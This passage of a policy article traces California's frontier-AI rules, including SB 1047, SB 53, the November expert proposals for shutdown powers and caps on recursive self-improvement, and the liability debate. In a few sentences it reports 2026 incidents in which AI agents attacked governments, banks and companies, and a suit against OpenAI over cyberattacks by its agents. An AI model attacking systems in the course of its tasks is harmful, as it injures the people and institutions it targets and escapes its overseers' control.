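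The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November, a little over two years after the veto. According to his announcement, which Random Length News published, they want the state to set baseline safety standards in place of the companies' own and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

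The November proposals would change SB 53's basic approach. Illinois's auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, but under the proposals the state would set the standards the company must meet. This would also remove the weakness in SB 53's capability thresholds, if the state could write better ones. SB 1047 had left most of the testing to developers, so the experts went further than the vetoed bill on this point.

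CalMatters listed several smaller changes:

- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Companies would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models in an emergency.
- A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors would fund CalCompute.

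The proposed state power to order a shutdown could revive the 2024 argument about open-source models, unless a bill's author decides early whose copies of a model the order would cover.

The most novel proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, and would require developers to disclose how much computation they spend on automating AI development. SB 1047 had no similar provision. A cap would need a new kind of threshold, based on what a developer uses computation for as well as how much it uses for training. The state could use the disclosures to set this threshold. It would be hard to define, because developers use AI for ordinary programming, and it isn't clear when that becomes an AI system designing its successor.

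The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. According to the recommendations, a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the 2025 working group, was by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Responding for the company, he said he was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

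None of this had legal force when Newsom published it. Legislators could not introduce bills to carry it out until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Where the provisions came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations predates SB 1047, which often gets credit or blame for it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states now use its threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much computation, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*.

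The safety frameworks came mainly from the companies. SB 53's findings note that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. The EU AI Act also requires companies to disclose safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version. European law may have made SB 53 easier to accept, since companies that sell in Europe had to prepare similar documents anyway, but nothing in the bill's text shows that Wiener copied the European law.

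SB 1047's own contributions are spread across several later laws. SB 53 adopted its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, while New York and Illinois adopted its 72-hour deadline. All three states also kept its exceptions for publicly available information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The bill also established the idea that a state could regulate only the few largest developers, which has outlasted the $100 million figure.

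The 2026 incidents explain the state-ordered shutdown and the limits on self-improvement better than SB 1047 does. CalMatters reported that Newsom convened the experts after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies. The bill and the incidents could both plausibly have influenced the inclusion of outside checks and the ability to shut a model down, since SB 1047 included them before any such attack took place and the incidents gave politicians a reason to return to them.

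### Whether the veto delayed liability

Stein and Harris criticised both the veto and the study that followed. In their view, injured people should be able to hold AI companies accountable, and SB 1047 was a modest step towards that. They compared the study by Newsom's working group to those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for to delay regulation. The final report came out more than halfway through the year's legislative session and had nothing substantial about liability. They predicted that legislators would expect another veto if they tried again, and said the governor had held up serious liability bills for at least two years.

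The prediction has held up for frontier models. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, and the New York and Illinois texts state that they give private citizens no right to sue over violations.

However, Stein and Harris overstated what injured people lost when the bill was vetoed. SB 1047 gave enforcement to the attorney general, so victims could not have sued under it either. It would have helped them mainly indirectly, because its statutory duty of reasonable care and detailed test records might have made an ordinary negligence case easier to win. All three later laws leave existing legal duties in place, so people can still bring such cases, but without that help.

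Defenders of the narrower approach can point out that it spread. WTOP reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, which gives their shared rules close to national reach. A bill as demanding as SB 1047 might have stayed in California, or led Congress to override the states sooner.

Illinois based a new law on SB 53 and added audits. But New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, and Hochul used SB 53 to weaken it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Hochul might have had a tougher law to copy, or she might have vetoed the RAISE Act because she had no easy compromise.

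A court may settle part of the argument about liability. In the week of the November recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins under existing law, the lack of a liability law will have mattered less than Stein and Harris feared. If he loses because no law made OpenAI responsible, legislators will have a much more concrete reason to write one than they had in 2024.
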